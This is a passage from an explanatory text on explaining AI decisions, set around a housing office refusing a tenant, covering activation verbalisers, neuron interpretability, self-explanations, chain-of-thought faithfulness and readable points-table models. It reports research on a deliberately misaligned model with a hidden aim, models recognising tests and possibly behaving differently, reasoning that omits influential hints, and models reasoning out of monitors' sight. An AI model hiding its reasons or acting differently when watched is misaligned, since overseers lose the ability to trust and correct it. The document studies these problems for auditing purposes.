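A verbaliser is a language model with extensive general knowledge. A true statement from it helps to explain a recommendation only if the information came from the processing of the model being explained. The information may instead have come from the input text, which leaves traces in the activations, or from the verbaliser's own weights.

Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues (2025), in *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?*, tried to separate these sources for two methods older than NLAs. Patchscopes inserts an activation into a copy of the model without further training, and LIT trains a model to answer questions about activations. Earlier papers had tested both on simple facts, such as a country's currency. Li and colleagues gave the same questions to a model that saw only the input text. With Llama 3.1 8B, an open model,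 the text-only model averaged 64%, the same as LIT, while Patchscopes averaged 38%. With a second open model, the text-only model scored higher than both methods. High scores on those questions therefore couldn't show that a verbaliser had read anything beyond the input.

For a harder test, the team invented people with made-up countries, foods and games, and trained a model on their biographies. Two verbalisers that had not been trained on the biographies then had to recover these facts from the model's activations, and both scored zero on every attribute. More worryingly, when the verbalisers had been trained on the biographies and the model under study had not, accuracy ranged from 12% to 50%. Faithful verbalisers would have scored zero, but these were reporting facts from their own training. In a housing case, a sentence such as "tenants like this usually default" could get into an explanation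 in the same way, even if that idea played no part in the advice.

Three months later, Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, reported better results from broader training. An activation oracle takes activations and a question in ordinary English, and answers the question. They trained theirs on about a million examples of tasks that included answering questions about a model's hidden instructions, answering yes-or-no questions about texts, and predicting the words just before or after an activation. On their own version of the invented-people test, accuracy rose from about 5% without training to about 14% for open models, and reached 35% for Claude Haiku 3.5. Another test used models that hint at a secret word without ever stating it. The oracle named the word 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best earlier method of reading activations.

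The secret word was not in the input, so the oracle must have recovered information from inside the network. But it was wrong about four times in five, and Karvonen and colleagues warn that it often produces an answer when it has little evidence, because they did not train it to express uncertainty.

An official can ask an oracle, "Did the tenant's nationality affect this advice?", but a leading question like this is a poor way to use one. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues trained their own oracles and found that rewording a question could shift scores by ten percentage points in either direction. They also found invented answers harder to recognise than with an NLA, because an oracle can base one on the details in the question. If an NLA's output mentions nationality unprompted, that is better evidence than an oracle's "yes".

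Fraser-Taliente and colleagues acknowledge that a language model with the full text would probably also do well on most of their benchmarks, so those results are weak evidence that NLAs pass the test the older methods failed. Their audit of a deliberately misaligned model is stronger evidence. Researchers had trained a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 to pursue a hidden aim, and AI agents tried to work out what it was. According to Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), agents with an NLA succeeded 12% to 15% of the time without seeing the training data, while agents with other tools succeeded less than 3% of the time.

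However, that NLA had started as a copy of the misaligned model, so the verbaliser's own weights also contained traces of the hidden aim. An auditor can accept this because the aim was in the model either way, but an explanation of one tenant's refusal has to be about the calculation that led to it.

Blasi Núñez, Barmina and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders*, avoided much of the problem. They ran the same prompt through an original model and an altered version that had learned a secret word, subtracted one activation from the other, and gave the difference to the original model's NLA. The NLA named the secret word for most of the altered models, even though the original model had never learned it. It did less well than specialised methods at recognising models with harmful training.

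### Readable neurons and more modest laboratories

Sparse autoencoders became popular because researchers had largely given up on reading individual neurons. A 2023 OpenAI project could interpret about 1.7% of the neurons it examined, even by a generous measure. Cammarata, who started that project and now works at the interpretability company Goodfire, argued in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (October 2026) that poor tools were largely to blame. Cammarata estimates that about 90% of neurons in the open model Qwen3-32B have one main job, if positive and negative activations are counted separately. The estimate is deliberately rough because it depends on how many weak activations are included and what counts as a single job.

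Goodfire's companion paper, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), tested whether a label predicts when its unit will be active, a test that "arrears" failed for h2. Given only the written description of a neuron, another model could tell passages that activate the neuron from random text with 95% accuracy. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) examined what neurons add to the output instead of what activates them. One neuron responded both to a password-cracking tool and to the fourth Gospel, which seem unrelated, but it adds the word "John" in both cases. In the sampled cases, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once about 1% of the time or less.

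These results are encouraging for engineers, but a network of readable parts can still be far too big for a person to read. Tigges and colleagues could switch off the weakest 92% of neuron activations in their model with little harm to its predictions. That left 320 active neurons per layer for each token, so a 500-token page of advice would leave 160,000 activations to read in each layer. Larger models don't seem to be simpler. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026), a study of 23 open models, reports that larger models need a smaller share of their neurons for each token but a greater number. The largest Gemma 3 model needs about twenty times as many as the smallest.

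*Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (2026) reports that single neurons usually detect harmful text less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples.

In December 2025, Google DeepMind's team announced that it was moving away from ambitious attempts to reverse-engineer networks. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, Smith describes the change as a turn to problems the team can solve directly. Nanda adds in *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* that progress should show up on tasks researchers can test with today's models. Anthropic's team described a similar change a year later. Lindsey gives several reasons for it, including that there are a growing number of real incidents to investigate and that newer models solve more problems without writing out their reasoning.

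Lindsey says that Anthropic now monitors its models in use with systems based on tools that turn activations into text, but that the team doesn't consider them reliable enough to be a primary line of defence. A monitor is worth having even if it catches only some problems, but an explanation given to a refused tenant has to be right about that tenant. That standard is higher than the one for a primary line of defence, which these tools have yet to meet.

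### From a readable sentence to a verified one

The housing office's network is small enough that an engineer can trace its entire computation in an afternoon, but the tenant would learn little more from the trace than from a letter with the recorded figures and a counterfactual.

Advice from a language model is harder. Suppose that an NLA's descriptions of the advice on a tenant's request keep mentioning "recent immigrant". Anyone can read that, and it would alarm any official. It is not yet a finding about the advice, and several kinds of work lie in between:

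| Open question | How to check | What it takes |
|---|---|---|
| Did the verbaliser invent it? | Compare it with the tenant's file, and see whether it recurs at neighbouring tokens | The file and the descriptions |
| Could any model guess it from the file? | Ask a model that sees the file and no activations | Access to a second model |
| Does the advice change without the cue? | Remove the cue from the file and run the request again, several times | Access to the system |
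| Does the internal representation affect the advice? | Edit the description, add the resulting difference to the activation, and compare with a random change | The weights, a trained NLA and an engineer |
| Does this happen to other tenants? | Repeat the test on many past files | Records, computing time and an auditor |

The first check to try is removing the cue. If the advice changes consistently, the office has grounds to set it aside, however accurate the verbaliser was, because the verbaliser only suggested what to remove. An unchanged recommendation is harder to interpret. The model may encode the tenant's background without using it, as with the probe for age, or it may be inferring it from other cues, as when replacing the vodka did not stop the Russian answers. An engineer would then have to intervene on the activations.

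Few public bodies can do that today, because it requires the model's weights, which commercial suppliers usually keep private, and an NLA for that model. Anthropic has released NLAs for several open models, and Blasi Núñez and colleagues found that these still work on lightly retrained versions, with a noticeable loss of quality only for the largest. Training a new NLA takes a lot of computing power. For an open model with 27 billion weights, the main training stage alone took a day and a half on sixteen high-end processors. The verbaliser then writes about 500 tokens for every activation it reads, so covering every token is impractical for texts longer than about 10,000 tokens. An office might investigate one disputed case this way, but it could not attach a description to every decision.

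These tools may be more useful to officials for testing a system before they buy it than for explaining its decisions. Using NLAs, Anthropic found signs that Claude had recognised a test on 26% of the problems in a popular coding benchmark, compared with less than 1% of the ordinary conversations it checked. A model that recognises a test may behave differently in real use. Making the test questions more like real requests tended to reduce these signs, which suggests that an office should test a new system on files that resemble its real ones, including typing errors and missing pages.

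A refusal letter should not include an unverified description. European law requires an account of the procedure "actually applied", and a tool that invents quotations can't supply one by itself. Such a description would also be unusually persuasive to a tenant or a judge, because it reads like a confession. An official who receives one from a supplier can ask which of the checks in the table the supplier ran, on which model version, and how often similar claims failed those checks.

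## Asking a language model to explain itself

An official who wants to know why a language model advised refusing a tenant can ask it. Asking requires no access to weights or activations, and the reply comes in ordinary language. Suppose the housing office's model is given the tenant's letter, the rent ledger and the guidance, and advises refusal. When the official asks why, it writes, "The tenant owes three months' rent, and the guidance sets a limit of two." This is a self-explanation, a model's own account in words of why it gave an output. Any official can understand this explanation, and it sounds right, but it would read the same if the tenant's surname had led the model to advise refusal.

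### Before the answer, after it, or about another case

A model writes an explanation of its answer in the same way as any other text. Its advice is now part of the input, but it has no separate record of its reasons. It can still use the activations it computed while processing the file, so its explanation could be accurate. However, its training text also contained many refusals followed by reasons, and it could produce a plausible reason for this refusal from that general knowledge alone.

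A model writes its chain of thought before its answer. Each sentence becomes input for the tokens after it, so the written reasoning can affect the advice, which a later explanation cannot do. The reasoning may also have no effect, because the model's activations may already favour refusal once it has processed the ledger, before it writes any steps. An engineer who can edit the chain can test a step by changing "three months" to "one month" and letting the model continue from there. If the advice stays the same, that step probably mattered little. Suppliers of commercial models often withhold the full chain, so a public body may see only a summary, or nothing.

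The model can also write a counterfactual about itself, such as "With two months of arrears, I would have advised approval." This is a claim about what the model would do with a different file, so the office can test it.

### What training rewards

Developers commonly train language models on people's preferences. People see two answers to the same request and choose the better one. A second network, called a reward model, learns to give each text a score r that fits these choices:

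P(A preferred to B) = sigmoid(r(A) − r(B))

The developers then adjust the language model so that it writes texts with higher scores. Suppose the surname determined the advice, and the model could write either "the arrears are above the limit" (A) or "the surname resembles those in refused files" (B). If r(A) is 3 and r(B) is 1, we would expect people to choose A about 88% of the time, and training makes sentences like A more common. Neither the people nor the reward model has information about what determined the advice, so the score can't depend on it. Training therefore rewards plausible explanations whether or not they are faithful.

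Models that write long chains of thought are usually trained further with a reward that depends mainly on the final answer. This favours reasoning that helps reach the right answer, but a chain that leaves out something that influenced the answer receives the same reward as a complete one.

### Guessing the model's next answer

Researchers have no list of a model's true reasons to compare with its explanations. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (Mayne, Kang and colleagues, 2026) instead measures whether reading an explanation makes someone better at predicting the model's answer to a similar case, as it should if the explanation reveals what the original answer depended on.

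They tested 18 models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, on 7,000 pairs of related cases, 1,000 from each of seven datasets. Six datasets are tables of records on subjects such as heart disease, income and employee turnover, and the seventh consists of dilemmas for self-driving cars. The pairs from the tables are existing records that differ in one or two features, which avoids the impossible combinations that LIME's artificial applicants can have.

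Each test had four steps:

1. The model under study answers the original case and explains its answer.
2. A predictor, which is another language model, sees that answer and the related case, and guesses how the model under study will answer it.
3. The predictor guesses again, this time with the explanation.
4. The model under study answers the related case, which shows whether each guess was right.

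Five predictor models made the guesses, and the team averaged their accuracy. It then calculated the normalised simulatability gain:

gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

If a predictor is right 70% of the time without explanations and 79% with them, the gain is 0.09 / 0.30 = 0.30, which means the predictor makes 30% fewer errors. A gain of 1 means perfect prediction, and a negative gain means the explanations made the guesses worse.

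All 18 models had a positive average gain, between 11% and 37%. For GPT-5.2, the predictors' accuracy rose from 72.5% to 82.1%, a gain of 35%, but they still guessed wrong more than one time in six.

Some of those errors are unavoidable because a model may answer the same question differently on another run. The team asked two open models the same questions repeatedly to estimate how well a perfect predictor could do. Qwen 3 32B reached a gain of 36% out of a possible 78%, and Gemma 3 27B 35% out of a possible 91%. Random variation explains less than half of the shortfall.

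Explanations also helped some predictors more than others. The two strongest improved by about 5 percentage points overall, and the other three by 11 or 12. The predictors tended to expect a different answer whenever the facts changed. In pairs where the answer had stayed the same, they wrongly predicted a change 17% to 39% of the time without explanations and 12% to 20% with them.

Because the predictors were all language models, the gains may not carry over to officials. *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (Hong and Roth, 2026) tested people as well as models and also found that explanations helped, though in only one domain and with related cases written by a language model. A housing officer might predict better than either group because of long experience with tenants, or worse because they mistakenly assume the model weighs facts as a colleague would.

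An official could learn to predict a model's answers very well and still get bad advice from it. On the six datasets with known outcomes, no model in the main comparison averaged more than about 67% correct answers, so even the most accurate one was wrong in about a third of cases.

### Whether the model knows more than an outsider

Mayne and colleagues tested whether any sensible explanation of an answer would help a predictor as much as the model's own, a question that also arose about activation verbalisers. They replaced each explanation with one from a different family of models that had given the same answer. The models' own explanations produced larger gains in every family, with differences ranging from 1.7 percentage points for Gemma 3 to 4.3 for GPT-5.

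One pair of cases concerned a woman in an entry-level sales job on a low salary. GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 both predicted that she would soon leave. GPT-5.2's explanation stressed that she had been there for less than three years, while Sonnet's stressed that the pay and position were low for someone her age with a degree. In the related case, she had a postgraduate degree and had been in the job for three to five years. GPT-5.2 switched to predicting that she would stay, but Sonnet did not. All five predictors guessed both models' answers to the related case correctly when they saw each model's own explanation, and incorrectly when the explanations were swapped.

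This is good evidence that self-explanations contain something an outsider's explanations lack, but the difference is small. For the GPT-5 models, their own explanations gave a gain of 35.9%, and outsiders' explanations gave 31.7%. Outsiders' explanations thus provided almost nine-tenths of the benefit, and an even larger share in the other four families. The models may weigh facts in similar ways, which would help an outsider guess correctly. Even so, most of what an official learns from a helpful self-explanation could have come from another capable model explaining the same answer.

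### Explanations that misled every predictor

Mayne and colleagues call an explanation highly misleading if all five predictors guess wrong after reading it. This happened in about 6% to 15% of cases, depending on the model. The rate was highest for the smallest Qwen model and around 7% for the leading commercial models.

In one dilemma, a self-driving car's brakes have failed. The car can continue into a barrier and kill the four men inside, or swerve and kill four women who are crossing on a red signal. GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5 both chose to continue. Claude explained its choice by citing the principle of not actively harming people, and GPT-5.2 cited a preference for staying on course over swerving. When the team swapped the genders, both models chose to swerve. Following a principle of inaction would have led to the same choice both times, though the team recorded only one answer to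 each version, so chance may have affected the results.

In another example, Claude Sonnet 4.5 predicted that a white woman who worked as an executive and had never married earned more than $50,000, and gave her occupation as the main reason. It predicted that an otherwise identical woman who was Black and divorced earned no more than $50,000. The first explanation discussed the gender pay gap but never mentioned race or marital status. Because both differed between the two women, the comparison doesn't show which of them affected the prediction.

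Such cases fit the worry that preference training teaches models to hide embarrassing reasons, but the wider results only partly support it. In the income data, changing a person's education made a misleading explanation about 1.5 times as likely, while changing race, sex or age made almost no difference. The team concludes that models mostly struggle to describe how they use the facts most relevant to the task. However, the average gain was only 6% on the driving dilemmas, compared with 43% on the diabetes records. For all the Gemma 3 models, explanations of the dilemmas made the predictors less accurate.

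The team also examined intermediate versions of Olmo 3, an open model. The gain stayed flat or fell while the model learned from general text, and mostly rose during the later stages, which taught it to respond to requests. If training for pleasing answers harms faithfulness, something else in those stages more than outweighed that harm in this model.

A model's low stated confidence is a limited warning that its explanation may be less helpful. Explanations improved the predictors' accuracy by 11.9 percentage points when stated confidence was high and by 4.5 when it was low. Stated confidence did not show whether the answer was correct, and low-confidence answers were right more often. An official could reasonably doubt an explanation given with low confidence, but shouldn't accept advice because the model's stated confidence is high.

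### Counterfactuals a model writes about itself

A counterfactual can fail by overstating the change needed or by being false. The housing office's scoring network would have approved the refused tenant at an income of €2,500 a month instead of €2,000. The statement "You would have been approved with an income of €4,000" is true, but it describes a raise four times as large as necessary. If the statement gave €2,100 instead, it would be false, because z would still be negative, at −0.4.

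*LLMs Don't Know Their Own Decision Boundaries* (Mayne, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) reports that language models misjudge how much a case must change to get a different answer from them. When asked for a changed case that would get a different answer, the models usually produced one that worked but changed far more than necessary. When asked for the smallest such change, they tended to change too little, and the answer stayed the same. A tenant told to change too much might give up, and one told to change too little might make the change and be refused again.

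Kalyvas, Filandrianos and colleagues (2026), in *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs*, obtained more encouraging results with larger models. They tested ten open models, with about 1 billion to 70 billion weights, on two tasks: judging whether a film review was positive, and judging whether one sentence follows from or conflicts with another. Each model classified a text, made a small edit meant to change the classification, then classified the edited version. They measured faithfulness as the share of edits that changed the model's own answer. This share rose by 12 percentage points with each doubling in model size, and most edits stayed close to the original text.

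That trend can't continue indefinitely, since the share can't exceed 100%. The 18-model study found a similar rise from small to medium-sized open models but no clear trend among commercial ones. Buyers therefore have good reason to distrust explanations from very small models, but little reason to expect the largest model available to explain itself best.

Kalyvas and colleagues also tested a version of the instructions in which the model first had to identify the main evidence for its answer and then edit that evidence. The edits became smaller and fell more often on words that people had marked as important, but they changed the model's answer less often, so the explanations were more plausible but less faithful. Keeping the classification and the edit in a single conversation gave the highest faithfulness in 12 of 20 combinations of model and task.

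An office that asks its model to "identify the key factors in the refusal, then say what should change" may therefore get a letter that is more convincing but less reliable. The film reviews and sentence pairs were also much simpler than a tenant's file, where arrears, income and the guidance may all interact.

### What the chain of thought leaves out

In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, Chen, Benton and colleagues (2025) tested whether a model's written reasoning, or chain of thought, mentions something known to have influenced its answer. They gave models multiple-choice questions with and without a planted hint, such as a professor's supposed opinion. When a model switched to the hinted answer, the researchers checked whether its reasoning acknowledged the hint. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's reasoning did in about 25% of these cases, and DeepSeek R1's in about 39%. A caseworker's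 remark in a tenant's file that the tenant "seems unreliable" could similarly change a model's advice while its written reasoning discusses only the arrears.

This kind of test is becoming less useful because newer models follow planted hints less often, which leaves researchers with few cases to examine. Mayne and colleagues quote Anthropic as acknowledging, in its documentation for Claude Sonnet 4.5, that it had no workable dedicated evaluation of reasoning faithfulness. They applied their own measure, which doesn't depend on tricking a model, to the full chains of thought of the Qwen 3 models. Predictors learned less from these chains, which averaged 722 words, than from the explanations written for the user, which averaged 135. An official who receives only the shorter explanation may not be missing much that would help in anticipating the model.

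Reading a model's chain of thought can still reveal things that its finished explanation leaves out, and AI companies have used this to catch misbehaviour. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025), a position paper by researchers from several of these companies and other institutions, recommended the practice but warned that it might be fragile. The paper argued that developers should consider how their decisions affect the ability to monitor models this way.

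By late 2026 there was evidence of the decline the paper had warned about. *Astra appears to think without showing its work* (Constantin, 2026) reports that safety researchers thought OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra did less of its reasoning in visible text. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, who co-wrote the position paper, warned against a race toward models that nobody can monitor. Lindsey cites OpenAI's finding that Astra's chain of thought is harder to monitor than that of the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. Anthropic found that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning.

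OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) links this ability to how well a model predicts text in its initial training. The usual measure is perplexity:

perplexity = exp(−average of ln p)

Here p is the probability the model gave to each token that came next. A model that always gives the right token a probability of one in eight has a perplexity of 8, and a model that predicts text better has a lower perplexity. OpenAI found that lower perplexity, along with some changes in architecture, improves reasoning without a written chain of thought. Reinforcement learning and training on text from other models can also increase a model's control over what it writes in the chain. OpenAI considers these imperfect indicators, but concludes that models will become harder to monitor through their chains of thought as they become more intelligent.

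The relationship is awkward for developers, because lower perplexity is one of their main goals. *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability* (draganover, 2026) gathers evidence that lowering perplexity consistently strengthens unwritten reasoning. According to the post, Astra is also reportedly a looped transformer, which passes its activations through the same layers several times and can therefore do more computation before it writes a word.

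A chain of thought is most informative when the model needs it to reach the answer. A model can compare three months of arrears with a limit of two without writing anything down, so its chain of thought in such a case may be little more than an explanation placed before the answer. Reconciling forty payments across several accounts is harder, and if a model has to write down intermediate totals to do it, the chain will contain part of the calculation. As models get better at reasoning without writing, fewer tasks will require this. When a supplier replaces the model, the new model's chain of thought may read just as well to the housing office but show less of how the model reached its advice.

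### Training models to describe their own computation

Developers could also reward accurate explanations directly, but they need cases where they know the right explanation. Plunkett, Morris and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Interpretability*, created such cases by training two OpenAI models to make choices, for example between flats or loans, using weights the researchers picked at random. The models could report these weights fairly accurately, although nobody had described the weights to them. Further training on correct reports made the models more accurate, including about choices they had not learned in the experiment.

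In *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*, Li, Guo and colleagues (2025) used the results of interpretability experiments on a model's activations and inputs as the correct answers for training. After training on tens of thousands of examples, a model generally described its own computation better than a different model could, even when the other model was more capable. These descriptions can only be as reliable as the experiments, and the previous section showed how easily a label on a sparse feature can mislead.

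In *Training LLMs for Honesty via Confessions* (2025), Joglekar, Chen and colleagues at OpenAI trained a model to follow its answer with a report on whether it had complied with its instructions. They rewarded the report only for honesty, separately from the answer, so the model lost no reward by admitting a fault. This removes the incentive to make an answer look better than it is, but a report on compliance does not explain why one tenant's facts led to a refusal.

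Mayne and colleagues suggest using simulatability gain as a training reward. Unlike a person's approval, the gain depends on what the model does in the next case. A model could increase it by explaining its decisions better or by making more predictable decisions. A housing office might welcome either, provided the more predictable decisions were no less accurate.

### Checks an office can run on its own cases

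None of this research used an office's own files, but staff can test a self-explanation without access to the model's weights. The basic test is to change one fact in a file and see whether the stated reason still predicts the advice. Staff need permission to run altered copies of the file and a setting in which test results can't affect a real tenant.

Before changing anything, staff should run the original file through the model several times to learn how much the advice varies. When they then change a fact, they should change it in every document that mentions it. If the ledger shows two months of arrears but the tenant's letter still mentions three, the test will show how the model handles a contradiction and reveal little about how it weighs arrears.

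Suppose the model's stated reason for refusing the tenant is that three months of arrears exceed the two-month limit. The results of 20 runs for each version might look like this (the figures are invented):

| Version of the file | Advice the stated reason predicts | Refusals in 20 runs |
|---|---|---|
| Original | Refuse | 19 |
| Two months of arrears | Approve | 3 |
| Different surname | Refuse | 18 |
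| Caseworker's remark "seems unreliable" removed | Refuse | 8 |

The arrears clearly matter, which is consistent with the model's explanation. The surname makes no visible difference, since a change of one refusal is within ordinary variation. But removing the caseworker's remark, which was not in the explanation, reverses most of the refusals. The explanation is therefore true but seriously incomplete, and an official who tested only the arrears would have accepted it.

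Staff therefore need to test details that the explanation omits, starting with those that should be irrelevant, such as nationality or gender, and with opinions added to the file. They should change one detail at a time, because changing two at once, as in the income example, leaves the cause unclear. If the advice stays the same, the detail may still have had an influence too weak to reverse this refusal, so borderline files make better tests than clear refusals.

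A counterfactual needs two checks. If the model writes that paying off two months of arrears would have led to approval, staff can run the file with two months paid off and then with one. The claim is wrong if paying off two months still leads to refusal. If paying off one month is enough, the tenant could have paid less than the claim implies.

An office can judge explanations in general by repeating the simulatability experiment with its own staff. Suppose caseworkers predict the model's advice on 100 altered files, and are right 70 times without the explanations and 79 times with them. The gain is 0.30, as in the earlier example, but 100 files may be too few to rely on. If the explanations corrected 15 wrong predictions and spoiled 6 right ones, a split at least that uneven would occur about 8% of the time even if explanations made no difference. Staff could also try explanations from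 a second model that sees the same file and advice. If those help just as much, the model's own account adds nothing the office couldn't get elsewhere.

One good test result isn't enough to certify a model's explanations. In *When Do Explanations Help In-Context Learning?*, Dhaini, Dejl and colleagues (2026) ranked self-explanations by two published measures of faithfulness and found that the two rankings can differ substantially. An office should record which test it ran, on which files and which version of the model, and repeat the test whenever the supplier changes the model.

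## Building a model that people can read directly

Attributions, counterfactuals and self-explanations describe a model that was trained with little regard for whether people could read it, and each can describe it wrongly. A model designed to be readable avoids this problem because its calculation is the explanation. The simplest example is a points table, which adds or subtracts a fixed number of points for each fact about a person. Models designed this way for photographs and documents usually make only the last stage of the calculation readable.

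### Replacing the housing network with a points table

The housing office could drop its network and use one line instead:

z = a − 1.5d + t + 1

The software would still recommend approval when z is zero or more. The table below applies this line to the refused tenant and to a lower-paid tenant, who earns €1,000 a month, owes four months' rent and has lived at the address for three and a half years.

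| | Points | Refused tenant | Lower-paid tenant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting points | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Monthly income | 1 per €1,000 | 2 | 1 |
| Months of arrears | −1.5 each | −4.5 | −6 |
| Years at the address | 1 each | 1 | 3.5 |
| Total from the points table | | −0.5 | −0.5 |
| Network's z | | −0.5 | +0.5 |

Either tenant could check the total by hand. An official can see that a year at the address offsets two thirds of a month of arrears for every tenant, and can question whether it should.

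The line is the formula that the network follows when both hidden units are positive, so the two models agree about the refused tenant. The lower-paid tenant's income is too low to turn on h1, so the network replaces 1 − 2 with zero. The points table keeps the −1, and that point makes the difference between approval and refusal.

Suppose the office keeps the network and uses the points table only to explain it. The explanation is exact for the refused tenant but false for the lower-paid one, because it gives reasons for a refusal that the network did not recommend. LIME's stand-in formulas can be wrong in the same way. If the office instead uses the points table to make the recommendation, the software recommends refusing the lower-paid tenant and the table gives the true and complete reason, but the refusal may still be a mistake.

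Whether the office should switch depends on the tenants about whom the models disagree. The network refuses only when h2 is above 1, and the table's total is then never higher than the network's, so the table refuses everyone the network refuses. The table also refuses some tenants whom the network approves, all of whom owe more than two months' rent for every €1,000 of monthly income. If officials followed the network's advice, these tenants got payment plans, and the office can check its records to see how many kept to them. If most did, the table would turn away people who could have paid.

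### Fitting points and curves to past cases

An office doesn't need a network to get a points table, because software can fit one directly to past cases. Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, describes a program called RiskSLIM that chooses whole-number points b to minimise

(1/n) Σ log(1 + exp(−yᵢ Σ bⱼxᵢⱼ)) + λ × (number of bⱼ that are not zero)

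Here xᵢⱼ is fact j about person i, and yᵢ is 1 if the predicted event happened to that person and −1 if it didn't. The first part penalises poor predictions, and the second adds a penalty of λ for every line in the table, which keeps the table short. One of the resulting tables predicts whether someone will be arrested within three years of leaving prison. It has five lines. One adds a point for people released between the ages of 18 and 24, and another subtracts a point for those aged 40 or over. A total of 1 means a risk of 50%, and a total of 2 means 73%.

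A readable table can still be unjust. Rudin mentions a hand-made American model from 1928 that counted being a "recent immigrant" towards a prediction that someone would violate parole. Anyone who read the model could at least see that factor and object to it.

An additive model replaces the fixed points with a curve for each feature:

z = β₀ + f₁(a) + f₂(d) + f₃(t)

The fifth month of arrears can now count for more than the first. A reader finds the tenant's value on each of three charts, reads off the height of the curve at that value, and adds the three heights to the constant β₀. The whole calculation is visible, but the charts don't explain why a curve has its shape, and that shape may reflect a quirk in the records.

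This form can't reproduce the housing network, where the effect of arrears depends on income and on years at the address. To capture such interactions, developers often add functions of two features, such as f(d, t), and draw them as maps with contour lines. The housing network can then be written as two maps and a constant, because the hidden unit h1 uses only income and arrears, and h2 uses only arrears and years. Drawing the maps would help an official notice that the network subtracts years from months, but a model can have this readable form and still contain such a mistake.

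Larger models of this kind can be too much for anyone to read, since twenty features form 190 possible pairs. In *BAM*, Koike (2026) adds that the maps from popular programs have irregular contours and sharp local jumps, so practitioners can't check them against what they know of the subject. Koike's alternative, BAM, allows each map only one smooth hill or valley. In a Titanic survival example, three maps contribute 0.005, −2.012 and 0.097 for one passenger. With a constant of −0.010, the total is about −1.92, so the model correctly predicts that the passenger died. But the models Koike tested for accuracy had 15 maps each, which is few enough for an auditor to study but probably too many to include in a refusal letter.

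### The argument against explaining black boxes

Rudin argues that institutions making high-stakes decisions should use readable models instead of explaining unreadable ones. A separate explanation can't match a complex model in every case, because if it did, it could replace the model. If it matches in 90% of cases, it is wrong in the other 10%, and the person reading it can't tell whether their case is one of those.

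Institutions might accept that drawback if complex models predicted much better than simple ones, but according to Rudin, they often don't when the data consist of records with meaningful columns. Rudin hypothesizes that a typical dataset has a large and varied set of accurate models, which probably includes a simple one. This variety is the same predictive multiplicity that makes recourse advice unreliable. Finding the simple model can take a lot of computing and expert work.

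Readable models can be more accurate, because people notice mistakes in them and in the data. Rudin worked on a project to predict failures in New York City's electricity grid, where the choice of algorithm changed performance by at most 1% on a fixed dataset. But interpreting the results and then reprocessing the data improved performance significantly.

Short models also leave less room for clerical error. COMPAS, the commercial risk tool behind the dataset of the same name, needs more than 130 factors about each defendant. If each entry has a 1% chance of a typing error, about 73% of the forms will contain at least one. COMPAS also leaves out the seriousness of the current crime, and Rudin suspects that many judges don't know this. A judge who could read the model would see that they still had to weigh the crime's seriousness themselves.

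The best-known evidence for the argument is a list of three rules that a program found in records from Broward County, Florida. It predicts an arrest within two years for men aged 18 to 20, for people aged 21 to 23 with two or three prior offences, and for anyone with more than three. Its error rates are similar to those of COMPAS, a trade-secret model that uses 130 factors, so the extra factors and secrecy did not make COMPAS more accurate in that county. The comparison provides little evidence about neural networks, because experts designed COMPAS without standard machine learning, and Rudin thinks people could read it if its owner published it.

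Rudin suggests banning black boxes for certain high-stakes decisions when a readable model performs equally well. A weaker rule would require organisations that introduce black boxes to report how accurate readable methods are on the same task. A public body could write the weaker rule into its next contract without waiting for a new law.

### How much accuracy a readable model gives up

Later benchmarks support Rudin on some tabular datasets and not on others. *XNNTab* (2025) compared methods on seven of them by F1 score, which accounts for both false alarms and missed cases and is 1 for a perfect model. Logistic regression, in effect a points table with decimals, came within 0.04 of XGBoost, a strong method that combines many decision trees, on three datasets. On the other four it trailed by 0.15 to 0.62. The largest gap came partly from choosing the wrong readable model. On that dataset,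 a single decision tree scored 0.93, compared with 0.36 for logistic regression and 0.97 for XGBoost.

Koike's results suggest that the accuracy lost by using a simpler model depends on how much the features interact. For predicting diabetes, a linear model ranked a random person with the condition above a random person without it 82.5% of the time. Curves raised this to 82.9%, and maps of feature pairs to 83.1%. For predicting bicycle rentals, curves cut the typical error from 142 to 100, and maps cut it to 49. BAM, with its simpler maps, had an error of 66.

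Published studies disagree about whether readable models are less accurate. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (Billa, Orlandi and colleagues, 2026) describes an evaluation of additive models, *Challenging the performance-interpretability trade-off* (Kruschel, Hambauer and colleagues, 2025), as strong evidence that models can be readable without losing accuracy. But *Beyond Black-Box Predictions* (2025) reports that newer additive models often perform worse than XGBoost and transformers, the type of network behind most language models. A plausible explanation, from *Enhancing AI Interpretability with Localised Architectures* (2026), is that additive models lose accuracy where many features act in combination but remain competitive on tabular data, especially in small datasets.

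Billa and colleagues tested 16 readable methods on 216 datasets. For yes-or-no predictions, no method was consistently best, and a dataset's properties did not reliably predict which would do best, so an office has good reason to try several on its own records. The study included no black-box models, so it can't show how much accuracy, if any, an office would lose by choosing a readable one.

An office can then express the loss of accuracy as a number of people. If the best readable model were one percentage point less accurate on the 6,521 people in the Canadian shelter records, it would get about 65 more of them wrong. Some offices might accept those extra errors in exchange for recommendations that people can check.

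### Naming concepts before deciding

Rudin's evidence on accuracy comes mainly from records whose columns already mean something. A single pixel of an X-ray means nothing by itself, so a points table for pixels would be useless. A concept bottleneck first turns the raw input x into named concepts c, and then computes the output y from the concepts alone:

c = φ(x), y = ψ(c)

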